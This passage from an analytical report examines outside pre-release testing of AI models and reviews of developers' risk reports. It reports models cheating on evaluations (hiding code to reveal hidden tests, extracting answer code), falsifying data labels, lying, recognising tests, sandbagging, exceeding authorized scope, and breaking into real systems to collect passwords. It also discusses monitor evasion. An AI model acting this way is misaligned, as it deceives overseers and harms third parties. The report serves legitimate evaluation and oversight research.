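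METR could do this because it had automated most of its tests. A study with human participants would have been much harder to repeat in two days. An AI monitor checked 385 of the runs for cheating and flagged 27. Staff then read those and confirmed 14. METR's main measurement is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The work on the first snapshot was still useful, because its failed runs had helped METR identify seven faulty tasks. Leaving those out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

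METR also relied on information from OpenAI. It sent the company a list of questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI said that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), similar answers had increased its confidence in its GPT-5 results. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. This is a sensible way to use a short test, but it makes the conclusion partly dependent on the developer.

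### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 300 of the programming jobs with a broken check, and the model never rewrites a check. If the runs are independent and the model rewrites the check with probability p in each, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − p)^300. For a rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out lower ones. For other numbers of runs, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

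A rate below 1% can still matter. At a rate of 0.2%, a 300-run test would find no cases 55% of the time, yet a model that did 100,000 such jobs a day would rewrite about 200 checks a day. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

Many published tests are much smaller. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10 times in each of three scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak information or leave a man to die. The model never did so, but with only 10 runs per scenario, the true rate of harmful action in each could still be as high as about 26%. METR described its sample as very limited and drew no confident conclusions from it.

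The runs may also be less independent than they look. If the evaluator repeats 10 jobs 30 times each, the test covers only 10 situations. If a fault affects a quarter of all kinds of job, there is still about a 6% chance that it affects none of 10 randomly chosen jobs, however often the evaluator repeats them.

Evaluation awareness weakens the result further. If the model recognizes the test in half of the 300 runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 150 are evidence about its behavior in real use, and the limit doubles to about 2%. If it recognizes the test every time, the runs may show nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. A tester who can read the model's reasoning can count the runs in which it mentions a test, but will miss any in which it recognized the test without mentioning it.

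### Apollo's two tests without a verdict

Apollo has twice declined to draw a conclusion from a short test. With Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time and "decided to not provide any formal assessment", according to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in a list of testers could easily have assumed it had found nothing worrying.

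Testing in the second case, GPT-6 Astra, produced more data. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested a near-final version for three days in six simulated environments, looking for strategic deception and sabotage. For two of those days, Apollo could run the model at high volume and read its reasoning. In one task, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs.

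Sampling error cannot explain such a large difference. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.10% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol. A smaller test could have missed Astra's falsifications, since at a rate of 0.17%, a test of 300 runs would have found none about 60% of the time.

Apollo ran another 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra produced no false labels. The earlier rate would have produced about 34. The falsification therefore seems to depend on what the model believes about the consequences, rather than being random error. When answering follow-up questions, Astra also sometimes repeated false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

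It was unclear why the rate was so low. In 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-effort setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the first setting. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Given this awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

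Astra's stated suspicion of being tested probably can't account for the whole improvement. If awareness prevented every falsification in half of the runs and changed nothing in the rest, Sol's 36% would fall only to about 18%, which is still around a hundred times Astra's rate. But Astra may have recognized many more tests than it mentioned. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is often shorter than Sol's and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs, so the lack of any mention of a test is harder to interpret. Astra may also be more honest than Sol. To distinguish these explanations, Apollo would have needed experiments that varied how realistic the task looked, and it had little time to design them in three days.

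UK AISI had a similar problem with Astra and could not finish testing how easily others can monitor the model when it works as an agent. System cards usually give more space to testers' findings than to the work they ran out of time to do, so readers can easily overlook these gaps.

### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also be inconclusive because the model cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final snapshot, a version with fewer safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

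The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

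Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. It raised the estimate for Sol at least 24-fold. Extra days with Sol would not necessarily have solved this problem, because METR mainly lacked long tasks that a model could not exploit.

Unlike Apollo, METR still reached a conclusion from other evidence. It believed that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker corroboration than a successful measurement would have been, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

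METR also found the obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI shared internal incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour, which suggests that the company would also notice worse tendencies. METR warned that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks the usual pre-release tests could not settle whether they had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Apollo found less misbehaviour and more awareness of tests in Astra, which is close to the pattern METR described.

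OpenAI had its usual right to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR may not have tested every later model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 among METR's evaluations, but no report on GPT-6 Astra. METR could have tested Astra without publishing a report, but outsiders have no METR measurement of Astra to compare with the one for Sol.

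### What a developer can still do before release

With several weeks left before release, a developer can retrain the model and ask the evaluator to repeat the test. Anthropic apparently had about three weeks after Apollo's tests of the early Claude Opus 4. In that time it changed the training but did not arrange a retest.

Developers more often have only days to act on a finding. METR shared its preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before the release. Retraining is risky then, since a hurried change could introduce a fault that nobody has time to find. The developer can instead change the software around the model or limit who may use it. OpenAI did both with Astra, through its new monitor for misaligned behaviour and a programme that gives selected users wider access to the model's cyber abilities. A company probably could not build such a monitor in a few days, but it could extend an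 existing one to catch another behaviour.

If the developer learned of the 18 rewritten checks five days before release, for instance, it could block changes to test files in its own coding product. Customers who run the model in their own software would not have that protection, so the developer would also need to warn them.

With only hours left before release, the developer's main choices are to delay, withhold a feature, or publish the finding and proceed. Publishing is reasonable when the finding is minor or uncertain, as with Apollo's results for Astra, because customers can then take precautions and other researchers can investigate. It is a poor response to a severe finding, because people who never read system cards would bear much of the risk. The developer can delay at any point, but delaying becomes more expensive once it has prepared a launch.

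### Whether an outside finding has delayed a release

No developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed a release because of an outside evaluator's finding. Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 is the closest case, but Anthropic didn't say the warning changed the release date.

This is weak evidence that delays never happen. Developers rarely announce release dates far in advance, so a company could postpone a launch by two weeks without anyone outside noticing. Confidentiality terms might also prevent the evaluator from mentioning the delay. To show that outside testing affects its decisions, a company could publish the planned release date, the date it received the finding and the new release date.

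In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Reuters reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

UK AISI had reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released that model anyway, with the finding in the system card. The contrast is uncomfortable, but differences between the cases might justify the different decisions. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra were mostly favourable, and nobody outside the company knows how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope. OpenAI may even have looked harder for the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra because of UK AISI's earlier result.

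OpenAI says that before staff can use a model like Astra widely, it has to go through internal alignment tests that can block its use. The company's published contract terms do not give outside evaluators that formal power, so they can only report a finding and hope that the company acts on it.

### Access after the July 2026 incidents

The incidents in outside cyber tests in July 2026 gave developers a reason to control testers' access more tightly. OpenAI's account of 4 August describes two different failures. UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Irregular had meant to keep its agents offline and told them they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment. The name of a fictional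 target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused its evaluations and added safeguards to the test environment. It also began work on a white paper about running such tests safely.

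OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks. The review was to cover:

- how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests and agrees on their scope;
- how it judges requests for internet access or reduced safeguards;
- what it expects from testers on isolation, passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and when to stop a test;
- how testers notify it of an incident and escalate the problem.

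These are sensible subjects, but the announcement set no rules for them. For example, it did not say how many hours a tester has to report an incident, or who settles a disagreement between a tester and OpenAI about internet access.

The tests of Astra a month later show some change in practice. Irregular reported running its evaluations without public internet access, and UK AISI simulated the internet in its test of supply-chain attacks. But OpenAI still gave SecureBio a version of Astra that would not refuse biological requests, and switched off its usual filters for the tests of ability. The incidents therefore seem to have affected where testers run a model more than which versions they receive.

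OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra now also covers evaluations and alerts staff who can stop a run. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard for its own development work, but the wording seems broad enough to include outside tests. If so, staff could stop an incident sooner, but OpenAI might also see test material that evaluators want to keep out of its records.

Tighter isolation also weakens the results, because a simulated internet gives a model more chances to notice that it is in a test. If evaluators must agree on scope and get approval for each setting, they will spend part of a three-day test on paperwork unless they finish it beforehand.

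## Outside reviews of the developer's own risk reports

Outsiders can also learn about a model without running it. A developer may write a risk report that uses its test results, training records and safeguards to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous the model is. An outside reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion. A tester who finds 18 rewritten checks provides new evidence about the model, whereas a reviewer might ask whether the developer had good grounds for writing that the model rarely cheats. A reviewer can accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it, as METR did with one of Anthropic's reports in May 2026.

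Reviewers sometimes see internal records, which could let them check whether a developer already knew about a reported finding. If a developer says it already knew about the rewritten checks, the evaluator who reported them cannot verify this. A reviewer could ask for the transcript or message in which staff first recorded the behaviour, and compare its date with that of the evaluator's report. The reviewer could then publish the answer in one sentence, without revealing how the developer trains its models.

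### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

METR came close to doing this in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to catastrophe, including planting weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of later models. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

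According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began its review on 20 August, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from the tests in the system card, and the evidence behind a decision about the model's safety level. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo about an early Opus 4 snapshot, and gave METR evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona that staff had seen in early snapshots.

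METR was therefore unusually well placed to check whether Anthropic had already seen most of what Apollo reported. Its published review doesn't cover this, because it was about the risk from the released models. But METR did give Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model perform badly on purpose at any point in training, even in earlier snapshots. In its own tests, Apollo had seen an early snapshot do this. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

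Anthropic had to correct one of those answers. METR had asked whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes innocent-looking reasoning less reassuring. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is a good reason to let reviewers ask follow-up questions. It also suggests that a company can be sincerely wrong about its own history because nobody has searched the right records.

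METR tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models, and a developer could probably have misled METR deliberately.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning by "instinct", without writing any of it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. The model might also recognize a test without mentioning it. METR considered significant hidden misalignment unlikely, and thought Opus 4 was too limited for such misalignment to cause much harm.

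Anthropic revised its report several times during the review. An earlier version of METR's text listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. METR didn't say which issues it dropped, so readers can see that the review had an effect but not what most of that effect was.

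### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR kept a better record of its next review. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after releasing the model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. METR received a version that included the five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with another draft review by the stress-testing team. It asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft of its own review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and METR then published a separate review of each version.

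In an appendix to the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR reprinted the issues it had removed after the revision: two significant ones, six minor ones, and one that Anthropic had settled in private and then addressed in the report. METR had objected, for example, that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, although other stages of training could also produce them. It had also wanted Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, so that someone could test whether Opus 4.6 had them.

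METR recommends reading its review of the February version because that review covers the report as METR originally received it. Someone who read only the later review would see a stronger report with fewer objections, and might assume that Anthropic wrote it that way without help. Publishing both reviews shows what METR contributed. Readers have no such record for Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4, where it is hard to separate what Anthropic already knew from what Apollo contributed.

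METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a pre-release reviewer would not have had.

METR's most serious doubts concerned the alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits that Anthropic relied on to reveal dangerous goals. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. If the model recognized the scenarios as artificial, its good behaviour in them proved little. METR also listed milder misbehaviour that suggested there was more to find, including the model's lies in Andon's business simulation. On METR's own tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, although METR used different infrastructure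 and checks for the two models.

METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in the system card, so METR needed no special access to raise this concern.

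Anthropic settled other objections privately. It never publicly explained how it had made Opus 4.6 less likely to refuse safety research, a problem UK AISI had found in earlier models. METR had wanted more analysis of what caused the improvement, but withdrew the complaint after Anthropic gave it some of the explanation. METR marked such cases "issue resolved by private correspondence", a useful label because readers can tell where they are relying on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

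Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it then said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but more inclined to suspect that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

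Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR ended up rewording one minor issue to reveal less about changes in training, and says it wants to limit future publication reviews to redactions. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor much more of its staff's use of Claude Code than the 10% then covered, and that someone try to defeat the monitoring. METR's *Featured Research* lists a report on its own attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, dated 26 March, two weeks after the review. Anthropic had presumably agreed to that work already, so the report isn't clear evidence that the company acted on the recommendation.

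### An argument that METR did not accept

In May 2026, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's broader risk report from February. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR again used some non-public material, including information from its previous review. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

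The main problem was another staff survey, about how employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research, since AI could substantially speed up that research and contribute to the same danger well before automating it fully.

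METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR supplied most of the case itself, using evidence that had accumulated in the three months since the model's release. This included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

METR again published an original and an updated review, and directed readers to the original. It expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines covered in the update. But METR still judged the support inadequate in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. So the changes improved this section less than the revisions had improved the sabotage report, or at least not enough to change METR's verdict.

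### OpenAI's written answers on gpt-oss

A reviewer's list of dropped objections shows that the developer made changes, but readers learn the developer's own reasons only if it publishes them. OpenAI published its reasons in 2025, after outsiders reviewed its attempts to make the gpt-oss models as dangerous as a malicious user could. OpenAI was testing whether fine-tuning could bring the models to its "High" level of ability in biology or cyberattacks.

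OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skill to run such experiments. A weaker outside attempt might have failed to produce a dangerous model, and OpenAI would then have learned little about the worst case. The reviewers instead received evaluation outputs and details of the fine-tuning method, and sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI says this feedback changed the final fine-tuning process. The research paper and the system card show which recommendations it adopted.

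This is a better reply than the ones Apollo and UK AISI received in system cards. The reviewer can dispute a written reason for rejecting a particular recommendation, and later events may show that the reason was wrong. A general statement that outside advice "informed" a release is too vague to test in this way. A developer also has to read every item to answer them all, which makes it harder to respond only to the convenient ones.

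The format has weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the answers, and "adopted" could mean anything from a new experiment to a small change of wording. It would be safer if the reviewer also published its own list, so that readers could compare the two. METR's published reports include a summary of its gpt-oss work, so readers have at least one account that OpenAI didn't write.

Developers could adapt the format for findings about behaviour by adding what they knew beforehand. For the 18 rewritten checks, the entry might state that staff had seen two cases in April, that the rate was new to the company, that the company had added a monitor instead of retraining the model, and that the evaluator had not repeated the test. An employee could write this in perhaps an hour if the records were in order. Unlike a phrase such as "largely mirrored", the entry would also distinguish what the developer claims to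 have known from what it decided to do.

### Limits on what reviewers see and publish

All of METR's reviews depended on the evidence Anthropic chose to share. METR could ask for more, and often got it, but only on subjects it knew to ask about. Reviewers can notice a gap in an argument more easily than they can notice that transcripts are missing.

The published reviews also came after release, by about five months for Opus 4 and five weeks for Opus 4.6. They could improve later reports and perhaps later models, but could not affect the decision to release. The timing may be changing as developers write reports on models they use only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an unreleased "Model 2" in its contents as well as Mythos 5. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment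 from "very low" to "low", and kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence than before.

METR reviewed these two parts of the August report in very different depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review of the automated research section, published on 5 November, drew on a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic supplied extensive internal data.

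That investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of its access, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data going back years, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

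The deeper access led to a more important disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) describes what appears to be the same threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It requires progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic had said that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic already has.

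Readers can't settle the matter because they lack most of the evidence. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learn more from this table than they would from unexplained redactions, but nobody else can use it to check METR's reasoning.

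Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, conceded this in a public reply. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The safety argument is reasonable, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or for commercial advantage. A regulator or second reviewer with access to the full text could judge this without publishing the redacted details. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

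### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These "embedded evaluators" could see problems as they arose during a model's development, whereas METR had to request documents about models that Anthropic had often already released. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

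Anthropic has made more specific arrangements. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By mid-October it had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access. Anthropic had discussed pilots in which nonprofits would pay for their own work. METR accepts model access and tokens from the companies but no payment for its evaluations.

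Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR if Anthropic dislikes the result.

The team's size is another concern. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is a fair objection to any claim that the team has checked everything, but a small team could still answer narrow questions very well. For example, with an employee's access, one person might need only an afternoon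 to find out when staff first recorded a behaviour that an outside tester later reported.

Much of the arrangement is promised but not yet in place. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, so it's unclear whether an embedded evaluator could publish a finding against the company's wishes. Jurkovic and colleagues note that their review predates the new access, and they expect different terms in future. McCandlish says the November assessment was also separate from the embedded programme. No embedded evaluator at either company seems to have published findings yet, and OpenAI has given fewer public details than Anthropic.

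### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR is also investigating four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by Irregular. As in Irregular's test of OpenAI's models, a misconfiguration had given the Claude models internet access, though they had been told they had none. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Anthropic signed an agreement with METR covering all four investigations.

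The inquiry led to the discovery of a fourth incident before METR had published anything. Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in July and disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

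In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over a stranger's machine, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and collected passwords from it. The transcript was already in Anthropic's files when the company wrote its sabotage report in February and when METR reviewed the report in March, but neither knew about the incident. METR could not have learned of it by asking, because Anthropic would have honestly answered that it knew of no such attack. A developer can support a claim that it already knew about a behaviour by producing the record, but if it says it has never seen the behaviour, it may not have looked.

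According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations like this to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. Its approach also includes interviewing employees and studying whether training encouraged the behaviour. That would let METR test Anthropic's explanation, which rests largely on the models' written reasoning and their answers to Anthropic's later questions.

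The inquiry was under way by early October, and METR does not appear to have published its findings. METR's other work for Anthropic in 2026 is a poor guide to how much it will be able to publish. Anthropic had a veto over some of that work but never used it, while redactions elsewhere removed most of the best evidence.

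## How much a report should count when the developer already knew

Under probability theory, an outside report of a behaviour often adds substantial evidence even when the developer already knew about it. How much it adds depends on how accurate the outside test and the developer's own test were, and whether they could have made the same mistake. Many readers of a system card would conclude that the report added little, because they see the outside finding followed by the developer's claim that it already knew. Most will never see the internal records that METR can ask for.

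### Two tests that agree

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of the claim.

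Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous propensity, such as switching off its own monitoring when a task goes badly. The developer's test detects the propensity in 80% of cases where it exists. It also gives a false alarm in 20% of cases where the propensity is absent, perhaps because odd instructions provoke behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

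Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the propensity. With a test that is right 80% of the time, 80 of those would test positive, along with 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 80 of the 260 positive results would be real.

An outside evaluator then runs an equally accurate test and also gets a positive result. If the two tests are independent, the second result multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, and raises the probability to 64%. When tests are independent, a harmless model that sets off a false alarm in the developer's test is no more likely than any other harmless model to set one off in the evaluator's.

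Suppose instead that the outside test copies the internal result half the time and is independent of it the other half. After a positive internal test, the outside test will be positive 90% of the time if the propensity exists (half of 100% plus half of 80%) and 60% of the time if it doesn't (half of 100% plus half of 20%). The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, so a positive outside result raises the probability that the propensity exists only from 31% to 40%. If the outside test always copied the internal result, the probability would stay at 31%.

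The starting probability matters a great deal too:

| Chance before any test | After a positive internal test | After an independent positive outside test as well | After a half-copied one instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 40% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 72% |

An evaluator can unintentionally copy a developer's methods by using the same public prompts or the same AI model to grade transcripts. UK AISI's program for testing Claude works much like Anthropic's own automated audit, so a quirk of their shared method could mislead both. Andon's business simulation has less in common with the audit, so agreement between the two would be stronger evidence.

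If the outside test is negative, its likelihood ratio is 20/80, or 1/4. This cancels the positive internal result and returns the probability to 10%. Results cancel this way only when the tests measure the same behaviour in the same conditions, which was not the case for OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### What the developer and the public each learn

In the example, the independent report raises the developer's estimate by 33 percentage points, more than its own test did. A developer at 31% has only a suspicion, and would be exaggerating if it then wrote that it already knew. A report of a known finding usually raises the developer's estimate less because the developer's own evidence is already strong, the report overlaps with its work, or both. After three independent positive tests, the developer would be at 88%, and a positive outside test would raise this only to 97%. The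 half-copied test, which overlapped with the developer's own work, raised its estimate only from 31% to 40%.

Unlike the developer, a public reader starts with only the outside result, and should put the probability that the behaviour was real at 31%. If the developer then says "we saw this too", and the reader believes it and thinks the tests were independent, that probability should rise to 64%. The developer's reply is therefore a reason to be more confident that the behaviour was real, even though it sounds like a dismissal of the outside finding. Anyone who believed Anthropic's reply to Apollo had more reason to think that the early Claude Opus 4 schemed, but not that the released model did.

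Readers may not fully believe the statement. Suppose they think the developer would always make it when it was true, and half the time when it wasn't. They would then expect to hear it 90% of the time if the propensity exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. These are the same figures as for the half-copied test, so their estimate that the propensity exists rises only to 40%. If the developer claimed to have already known about every finding, their estimate would stay at 31%, even if this claim was true.

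A developer's claim that it already knew about a problem is more believable when the claim also reflects badly on the developer. For example, if a company published a reassuring account in April and says in June that it had known about a problem since March, it is admitting that it left the problem out. A company that only wanted to look competent would be less likely to make that up.

The developer's statement that it already knew about the behaviour also affects how much credit the evaluator gets for discovering it. But an outside report that deserves no credit for discovery can still double a reader's confidence that the behaviour is real.

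### Testing whether a fix worked

The same calculation applies after the developer retrains the model. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the behaviour remains, or odds of 3 to 7, and its own retest is negative. With the accuracy assumed above, a negative result happens 20% of the time if the behaviour remains and 80% of the time if it has gone. The odds fall to 3 to 28, a probability of about 10%.

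An independent negative retest by an outside evaluator lowers the odds to 3 to 112, a probability of about 3%. If the outside retest copies the internal retest's result half the time, its likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two thirds, and the probability falls only to about 7%. An outside retest can remove most of the remaining doubt, but only if it is independent of the internal one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without a retest by Apollo, so readers lacked this evidence.

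The calculation may overstate the value of the developer's retest, because it assumes that the test works as well after the fix as before. If retraining taught the model to handle that test, the test might now detect only 40% of the cases where the behaviour remains, and a negative result would lower the probability from 30% to 24%. An outside test that the developer hasn't seen keeps its original accuracy, so a negative result on it would lower the probability from 24% to about 7%. This is another reason for evaluators to withhold some of their test material.

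Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because a model may recognize both retests as tests and pass them for that reason, even when the two organisations used different methods and never spoke. Their agreement would then be worth much less than 3% suggests. A negative retest, like 300 clean runs, cannot rule out a very low rate.

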